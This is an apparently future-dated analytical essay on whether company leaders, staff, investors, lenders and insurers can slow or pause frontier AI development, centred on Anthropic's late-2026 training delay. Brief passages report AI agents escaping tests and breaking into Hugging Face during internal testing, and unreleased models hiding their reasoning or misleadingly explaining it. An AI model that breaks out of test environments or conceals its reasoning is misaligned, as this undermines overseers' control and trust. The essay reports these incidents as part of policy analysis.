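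He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Those models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people used it for alignment. This is a reasonable argument for pausing later rather than earlier, although the 2023 models also gave governments something to start regulating.

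The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow anything down.

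Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion. Infobae's objection is partly met by the pretraining delay, which Anthropic had already chosen by late October without waiting for anyone else.

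In the November essay, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This sentence may be the most important in either essay for advocates, because it describes a unilateral stop and what would cause it. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei didn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wanted to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone.

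One reader of StanislavKrym's post offered a possible reason for Amodei's position. If there is about an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds AI quickly, but only about 60% if a rival does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone.

If Amodei does think this way, bad news about AI need not make him stop. Suppose he learns that alignment is much harder than he thought, and the two chances fall to 40% and 20%. Anthropic's involvement still adds 20 percentage points, so he continues, even though disaster is now more likely than not. He would stop only if he concluded that Anthropic was no safer than its rivals, or that by competing it made them more reckless. His written promise seems to cover more than that, but he hasn't said what evidence would trigger it. An advocate with access to him could usefully ask him to write down now which test results would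 change his mind.

### What became of earlier promises to pause

Anthropic used to have something like that list. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into levels of danger and set out safeguards for each. Under the policy, the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

The February 2026 revision dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. It still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders think that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

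Anthropic gave up the promise just as its models were approaching the abilities it was meant to cover. Defenders of the change can say that the old promise was hard to apply, because nobody had reliable tests for when a model had reached a dangerous level, and that nine months after it Anthropic delayed a model though no such promise required it to. But a commitment that a company makes to itself lasts only as long as its leaders want to keep it, and Anthropic's leaders were under more competitive pressure in 2026 than in 2023.

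In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly invoked the clause.

### What a six-week delay is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, and it could postpone dangerous AI by much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

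The group's model simulates recursive self-improvement. The forecasters run it under many assumptions, with and without a restraint, and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities. The six-week delay moves those dates back by only two to three days because it holds up one pretraining run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the true delay.

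The 14-day wait would do more, provided Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The effect can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, and each delay slows work on the next.

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the resulting delay at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the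 gain is so small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

All of these figures come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so the two analyses don't confirm each other. But the model would have to be badly wrong for Anthropic's current measures to provide the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day rule provides about four months. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

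The length of a delay is a poor measure of some of its benefits. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work, regardless of when dangerous AI arrives. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Better security could matter a great deal, because anyone who stole a model could run it without the safeguards and ignore any later pause.

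Amodei hopes that extra time will also go into testing models, understanding what happens inside them and running the company with fewer mistakes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The benefit of a delay depends on whether people do that work. If the staff who moved to safety go back to making models more capable in January, much of the benefit will end with the delay.

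Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as practice. No frontier company knows yet how to keep its best model from some of its researchers while letting others use it for safety work. Someone has to decide which projects count as safety work, and researchers have to respect that decision even when a better model is available. If Anthropic can't manage this for two weeks, lawmakers should know before they require every company to do it for 60 days.

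## What engineers and researchers can stop

Staff can delay work that their chief executive wants to continue, because nobody yet knows how to build a frontier model without them. A researcher who decides the work is too dangerous can leave, stay and argue, or join colleagues in refusing to do it.

How much any of this achieves depends on how hard the researcher is to replace. Leading researchers run clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and have skills that take years to acquire, so companies can't quickly hire more of them, as Brookings points out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most elite researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Most engineers have much less bargaining power.

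### What leaving does to a team

Suppose that ten people in a team of 100 think their work could cause a catastrophe, and all ten resign. If everyone is equally productive, output falls by a tenth until the company replaces them. If it can hire five suitable people a month, it fills the last post after two months and loses ten person-months of work, about three days of the whole team's output. But if none of the replacements is worried, the share of worried people on the team falls from 10% to zero.

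In an online debate about whether worried researchers should quit, one participant argued that quitting is a terrible trade because the typical replacement would be slightly less competent and much less aware of the risk. The participant thought that if many worried people had left years ago, AI agents would have started escaping from tests about a year later than they did, but at companies more inclined to cover it up.

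Others replied that skilled researchers aren't interchangeable. The calculation assumes that the ten who leave are average, but Samuel Marks said that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. If those ten do 30% of the team's work, output falls by 30%, and ten ordinary hires won't restore it. Another reply was that someone who leaves can put the same effort into fighting the company from outside. The example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and became one of the best-known forecasters of the danger.

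The calculation also assumes that people's level of worry never changes. OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded researchers in 2020 and again in 2024, yet in September 2026 its researchers raised concerns that led it to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Some people evidently become worried on the job, so the share of worried researchers doesn't stay at zero, though it may take years to recover.

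The effect of quitting depends on what the person was working on. A safety researcher who quits does little to slow work on making AI more capable, unless their research also improves the product, as research on human feedback did. The case for leaving is therefore much stronger for someone who trains larger models.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes telling all worried staff at AI companies to quit, whatever their role. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but doesn't expect one, and thinks that if companies race anyway, survival may depend on having worried people inside them. Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a few more resignations with public warnings would probably help even if no pause follows, though he isn't sure.

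### What departures have changed

The people who left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic took with them much of the experience of building GPT-3. OpenAI still released ChatGPT two years later, and by then Anthropic was competing with it.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike then joined Anthropic to do basically the same job. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Sutskever and Mira Murati each left to found an AI start-up. OpenAI lost talent through these moves, and a more careful rival may have benefited, but nearly all of that talent stayed in the industry.

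Moving to a competitor is easy in California, which refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff there to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. Google presumably wants to protect its secrets. But such a clause makes leaving more effective for a researcher who wants AI to slow down, because it keeps their skills out of the whole industry for up to a year.

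Equity can be a stronger restraint. Companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives some up. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose even vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released most former staff from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

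His refusal made it easier for the next person to speak. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, though without threatening anyone's vested equity. It began removing them on June 1, 2024, according to a company statement reproduced in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*.

Three days later, 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of AI's dangers aren't illegal. According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, they asked companies to ban non-disparagement agreements that cover risks, set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public. The letter can't have caused changes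 that both companies had already begun, and its signatories asked for the freedom to warn people, not for anyone to stop building AI.

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI since 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he resigned in September, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving them up probably made him more believable, since he could say he no longer gained from raising the company's value.

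Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race by itself (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). He wanted companies to coordinate, and suggested that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

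The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes what followed. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause, and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations.

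Coxon's resignation didn't cause all of this. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since the Hugging Face breach in July, and Jakub Pachocki had published a warning two days before Coxon quit. But thousands of people already held Coxon's view in private, and his resignation made it much easier for them to say so. Anthropic could replace him without undoing that effect. The next person to resign will probably reach fewer people than the 100 million Coxon reached.

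Coxon already knew that AI was dangerous before he left. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of the leading companies, 不懂经 (2026) observes that such people knew about the risk all along, and that some had joined because of it. But they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. An advocate trying to persuade staff to leave may therefore do better with evidence of broken promises than with another argument about superintelligence.

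### Arguing from inside

An employee who argues instead of resigning keeps their salary and their access to what the company is doing, but also keeps helping to build the technology they fear. The company loses nothing directly, so it has little reason to listen unless it shares the concern or thinks the employee might leave.

Executives do seem to fear that. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* that staff objections work partly because companies are scared their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. A credible threat to resign can therefore win changes while keeping the worried employee at the company, which resigning can't do.

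Curi reports that OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the growing abilities of its models ultimately drove its policies, and people close to the companies said that executives were also responding to a public backlash. Both explanations could be true, but it is hard to explain Brockman's decision to drop the donation by the models' abilities.

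These are changes in lobbying, and they take little of OpenAI's research time. According to 不懂经, some former employees told New York magazine that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. There are also limits to what companies will tolerate. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the accusations now seem false and that OpenAI probably wanted to make an example of someone after a leak.

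In November 2026 Axios published warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the companies' unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers had no reliable way to control them. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. Some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

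The published warnings changed no company decision that outsiders can see. OpenAI pointed to safety requirements it had already adopted, and Anthropic had chosen to delay its next pretraining run by late October. The political reaction was quicker. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

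Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a fair point, but it also counts against the company, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Staff who persuade their employer only to hold back a release protect the public from misuse but hardly slow recursive self-improvement.

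### Refusing together

A large group that stops work together is much harder to replace than a few people who resign. In the example above, the company hired five people a month and lost ten person-months when ten people left. If 60 people stopped together, it would need a year to replace them and would lose 360 person-months, more than three and a half months of the whole team's output. The loss is 36 times as large because six times as many people leave and the average vacancy stays open six times as long.

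Employees can change a company's decision by threatening to leave. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was reinstated. No comparable group has yet threatened to leave unless a company stops building more capable AI.

The best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of military work, took over. The staff ended Google's involvement but not the project, which later used Anthropic's AI.

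Google's restraint didn't last either. In early 2025 it dropped the section of its principles that prohibited applications "likely to cause harm". Hassabis told Time that he had not compromised in order to keep pursuing AGI, and cited geopolitical uncertainty. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use", although more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI replaced it under a contract that allows fully autonomous weapons, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

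Companies have also learned how to resist. Abdalla's *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* finds that successes like the cancellation of Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, have become rarer. Employers retaliate more often and write contracts that rule out cancellation in response to pressure from staff. Google fired 50 people in 2024 after protests against its work for Israel.

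DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise in 2026, mainly over military work, and have considered "research strikes". Lovely explains that staff would quietly hold back significant improvements to products such as Gemini while continuing with minor ones. This could protect them from being dismissed or replaced, because the company wouldn't know they were on strike. But the public wouldn't know about a secret strike either, and managers who discovered one would have good reason to distrust everyone who raised concerns. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who spent a year organising against military contracts, resigned in October 2026 because she thought petitions had not been enough. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

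Military contracts are also an easier target than AI development. Google could give up Maven without changing its core business, whereas a frontier company that stopped building more capable models would be giving up its main purpose. Lovely thinks workers can influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to stop the pursuit of AI that can replace human labour.

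American law gives a joint refusal some protection. Astral Codex Ten explains that when two or more employees act together over working conditions, this is "concerted activity", and the company can't fire them for it even if they have no recognised union. Purely political demands don't qualify. The complaint that AI might kill everyone probably doesn't either, because that would harm the rest of the world as much as the workplace. A demand about recursive self-improvement might qualify, because recursive self-improvement would automate the researchers' own jobs. Even lawful strikers can lose their jobs to permanent replacements, so being hard to replace protects researchers more than the law does.

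Staff might also be able to make agreements that their employers can't. Executives fear that antitrust law forbids rival companies from agreeing to slow down, but Astral Codex Ten argues that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and says Anthropic will build one if it doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's whether they would also strike against such a model. If both staffs would strike, neither company would have to fear that the other will get ahead. The essay admits that this example may be on the edge of what the law allows. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek could also still build such models.

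*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a more formal approach, a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months that takes effect only if enough people at every frontier company sign. Until then, a website would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signatures from each company, without naming the companies. Signatories would risk little before the pledge took effect if their names stayed secret, and no company would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

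The pledge is also fragile because every company must take part. The proposal lists seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each has an independent 80% chance of reaching the required number, the chance that all seven will is about 21%. Leaving some out makes success more likely but limits how long the others can stop without being overtaken. One commenter estimated that companies such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders.

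Stopping work would also be harder on some employees than on others. Senior researchers with vested shares could live without a salary for months, but many junior ones could not. Foreign staff on some American work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. A fund could replace lost pay, but it wouldn't solve the visa problem.

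### How automation changes staff leverage

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review that work, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic could lose 90% of them with little effect. If AI makes each engineer several times as productive, losing a tenth of them still reduces output by about a tenth, and the absolute loss is larger because each engineer now accounts for more work.

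Staff have less leverage when AI can continue the work after they leave. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work could continue unsupervised, the departure of a tenth of the staff would cut output by at most 7.4%. If Claude led 90% of the work, the same departure would cut output by at most 1%, and a strike by the entire staff would stop only a tenth of the work. People still supervised the work Claude led in August, so staff had more leverage then than this calculation suggests.

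Lovely therefore thinks that AI workers' power is near its peak, and Astral Codex Ten warns that they could start to become obsolete as soon as 2027. They will still be able to warn the public after they can no longer delay the work, as long as companies let them see what the models are doing. But using their leverage may make them lose it sooner, because a company that fears a strike has another reason to automate its research.

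## What investors can stop

A company that replaces researchers with AI needs fewer staff but more chips, and investors pay for many of those chips. An investor who fears the result can refuse to fund the company, argue privately with the people in charge, vote against them, or sell their stake. Each of these could halt a project in some circumstances, but by late 2026 those circumstances were rare among frontier companies.

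### Refusing money

Refusing to invest works if the company can't find the money elsewhere. That might have been true of DeepMind in its first years, when few investors took AGI seriously and Thiel's money would have been hard to replace. It is much less likely once a project looks profitable. The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely changes anything, because plenty of other investors will fund it.

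If a worried fund had stayed out of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, someone else would have bought its share of the offering. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and trading opened 34% above the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Buyers evidently wanted more shares than they could get at $83.

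Anthropic doesn't need new money soon either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held nearly $132 billion of it. The listing and a private sale of shares added about $107 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over seven to ten years, or $45 to $64 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly. Even with no revenue, its cash would cover roughly four or five years of those bills. The cash protects Anthropic from investors who want it to stop, but it would also let the founders pause for a long time without asking investors for money.

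### Jaan Tallinn's attempt to influence companies from inside

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, tried to influence AI companies privately. He doubted that AI was an existential threat until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He then put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He also wanted a seat at the table at companies that might take too much risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*.

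He joined DeepMind's board, but by his own account his fund owned only about 1% of DeepMind, and Google bought the whole company in 2014.

Tallinn later led Anthropic's first main funding round, which raised $124 million. He was glad to see a company focused on safety but thought that creating another competitor was "proliferation". He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, instead of taking one himself.

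In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic and the other AI laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained about companies that were concerned in private but avoided public steps to address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

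Investing in an AI company to displace careless money has an inherent problem. If other investors would have paid anyway, the company can ignore the careful one. If they wouldn't have, the careful investor has bargaining power, but the investment also brings another AI company into existence. Either way, the investor's influence is greatest before the first payment and fades as others invest. The whole $124 million round was less than 0.1% of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Tallinn may have made the company more cautious in ways outsiders can't see, and he gave his verdict three years before it delayed a training run. But he concluded that he had not steered the technology as he had hoped.

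Backers who also supply computing have more influence, as Microsoft showed in November 2023 when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic depends on several such suppliers. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company has committed roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, including $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX, $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Losing any one supplier would remove at most about a quarter of the total. A supplier that withdrew would also lose one of its largest customers. The SpaceX subsidiary belongs to Elon Musk, who has a competing AI business.

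### Voting

Shareholders could halt a project by electing directors who oppose it, but at several leading companies the founders can outvote everyone else. Zuckerberg can at Meta, and Page and Brin can at Alphabet. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1% of the ordinary vote. They would lose that control about three years after the number of founders still at the company fell below three.

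The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors, is a separate check, but ordinary investors have almost no way to enforce its terms. Outside shareholders can sue over them only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep that much throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). All the shares sold in the November offering came to only about 5% of the company, although the 10% threshold counts only voting shares, which are fewer than the company's total shares.

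Investors can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass. Proposals about AI have lost by wide margins. The Alphabet percentages below come from vote counts reported by TechGraph, and the Meta percentages come from *Meta AGM Results*.

| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Assess how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
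| Alphabet, 2025 | More oversight of the data used for AI | 12.4% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Address discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | More oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | Explain how it will meet climate commitments despite AI's energy use | 6.9% |

Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's human-rights risks in 2025, GeekWire reported. A year later they rejected the same climate proposal that Meta's shareholders rejected. Investors also filed it at Alphabet, according to Insurance Journal (2026). At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, a proposal for a report on how the company obtains its AI training data did better, winning about 36% of the vote in December 2024.

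Founders' votes explain only part of these defeats. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got 31% in 2026, but would have got an estimated 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. If the holders of those shares also opposed the 2025 proposals on AI, excluding their votes would roughly triple the support, to about 44% for the advertising assessment and 38% for data oversight. Most of the remaining votes would still be against both proposals, which asked only for information or supervision.

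None of these proposals asked a company to halt or slow the training of AI models, so nobody has yet measured how many shareholders would support a halt. Such a proposal might never reach a vote, because American rules let companies exclude proposals that interfere with ordinary business decisions. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

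### Selling shares

When an investor sells a share, the money comes from another investor, and the company's bank balance doesn't change. Berk and van Binsbergen see only two ways the sale could still affect the company. One is that the new owner might push harder for responsible behaviour, but that is unlikely, since the seller was concerned enough to sell and the buyer was willing to buy. Worried staff face the same replacement problem when they resign.

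The other way is to raise a company's cost of capital, the return investors require to fund it. If enough investors sell, the share price falls until others are willing to buy the extra shares. Those buyers earn a higher return on what they paid, and the company has to offer new investors that higher return too, so some projects that were barely worth funding no longer are.

This matters only if the change is large, and Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that it is tiny. They estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, which raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that had to earn 10% on a new data centre would then have to earn 10.0044%, an extra $440,000 a year on a $10 billion project. The share price would hardly move either. If a share's annual payout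 is 4% of its price, raising that yield to 4.0044% lowers the price by about 0.1%.

The effect is so small because the shares that concerned investors avoid have good substitutes. They tend to rise and fall with the rest of the market, so other investors need little incentive to hold more of them. The effect would be larger if concerned investors held more of the market, avoided more of it, or avoided shares that behaved less like the rest. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that concerned investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that entering or leaving a leading index of socially responsible shares had little effect on companies' share prices.

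AI shares may be harder to replace than the ones in the study, because no other industry offers a bet on superintelligence. That would make selling somewhat more effective, but people who would sell because they fear extinction surely hold far less than 2% of the market. On this analysis, a concerned investor would do better to keep the shares and vote, or to fund safety research that nobody else would.

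### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety could cost them money, partly because less cautious rivals might improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In an earlier draft, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risks, including human extinction, and 48 described the business.

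Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what it will do. But they make a future pause easier, because shareholders who bought after reading them would struggle to claim they weren't warned.

Other passages suggest the opposite. The draft called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and predicted that the market would reward trustworthy AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do, and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. He thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor could therefore reasonably expect Anthropic to accept delays, but not to stop competing at the frontier.

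Sharma proposes testing such commitments by asking the finance chief, before approving each launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's computing bills for three months are $11 to $16 billion, assuming even payments. The company could afford the delay because its existing models would continue to earn money.

### The share price on November 30

WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the company announced its training delay, eleven days after the shares began trading. If investors punished any restraint severely, the price should have fallen.

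But other news could explain the rise. The shares joined a set of MSCI's global stock indexes at the close that day, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the stock. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

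The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so the share price may already have reflected it. The shares were also volatile. They fell to $73.85 on November 25 and closed at $91.88 two days later, a 24% rise before the announcement. On December 3 they reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

At most, this shows that whatever else excited investors outweighed any dislike of a short delay. They would probably react very differently to an indefinite stop. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 43 times its revenue over the previous year, which makes sense only if investors expect many more and better models.

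On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay, talk of a wider slowdown had sent Nvidia's shares down 3%, Intel's 6% and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nvidia's fall was nearly 30 times the 0.1% effect of selling by concerned investors. A credible slowdown lowers expected chip sales, while selling shares in protest only transfers them to other owners.

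Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares that day, so the fall is not evidence of how their own investors felt. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, thought a training pause would not slow growth much, because customers could still use current models. Another analyst, Gil Luria, suspected that the two companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. If he is right, a slowdown that binds everyone could suit their shareholders but hurt those of chip makers.

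### Lenders and insurers

A lender is repaid with interest if AI succeeds but gets no share of the profits, so it has less reason than a shareholder to take risks. It could refuse a new loan, or write limits on risky conduct into the contract. However, a company deep in debt will find it harder to stop, and its lenders may be the first to object, because they need it to keep earning. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote, a Swiss bank, asked who would pay for AI's infrastructure if the race slowed, since "the leases, debt and power commitments remain".

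Lenders would slow AI most if they lost confidence in its profits. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, so some cautious funds can't buy them. The International Monetary Fund worries that disappointing profits could simultaneously lower share prices, make debts harder to repay and keep promised revenue from arriving. Such a credit squeeze would hit many AI companies together, which no worried investor can arrange alone. But it would come from doubts about AI's earnings, and persuading lenders that superintelligence is near could make them more willing to lend.

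Insurers have a more direct reason to care about accidents, because they pay for them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lack of insurance would stop a company only if it needed insurance to operate, and Anthropic is going ahead without knowing whether it can get enough.

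A law that required frontier companies to insure against catastrophe would give insurers something close to a veto, but governments don't always let insurers keep that power. When private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a nuclear accident, the US Congress limited the operators' liability in 1957 so that companies would build the plants anyway. Insurers also can't price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. But insurance could make companies pay for the risk of smaller disasters, such as a much larger version of the Hugging Face breach.

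## Whether one company's restraint spreads to its rivals

If staff, investors or a persuaded chief executive halt one company, the danger falls only if other companies don't carry on. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all said that AI could be catastrophic, and Katja Grace has asked what exactly prevents the four from agreeing to pause. She pointed out that they are rich and able, and that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she saw no sign that they were trying their hardest to persuade him.

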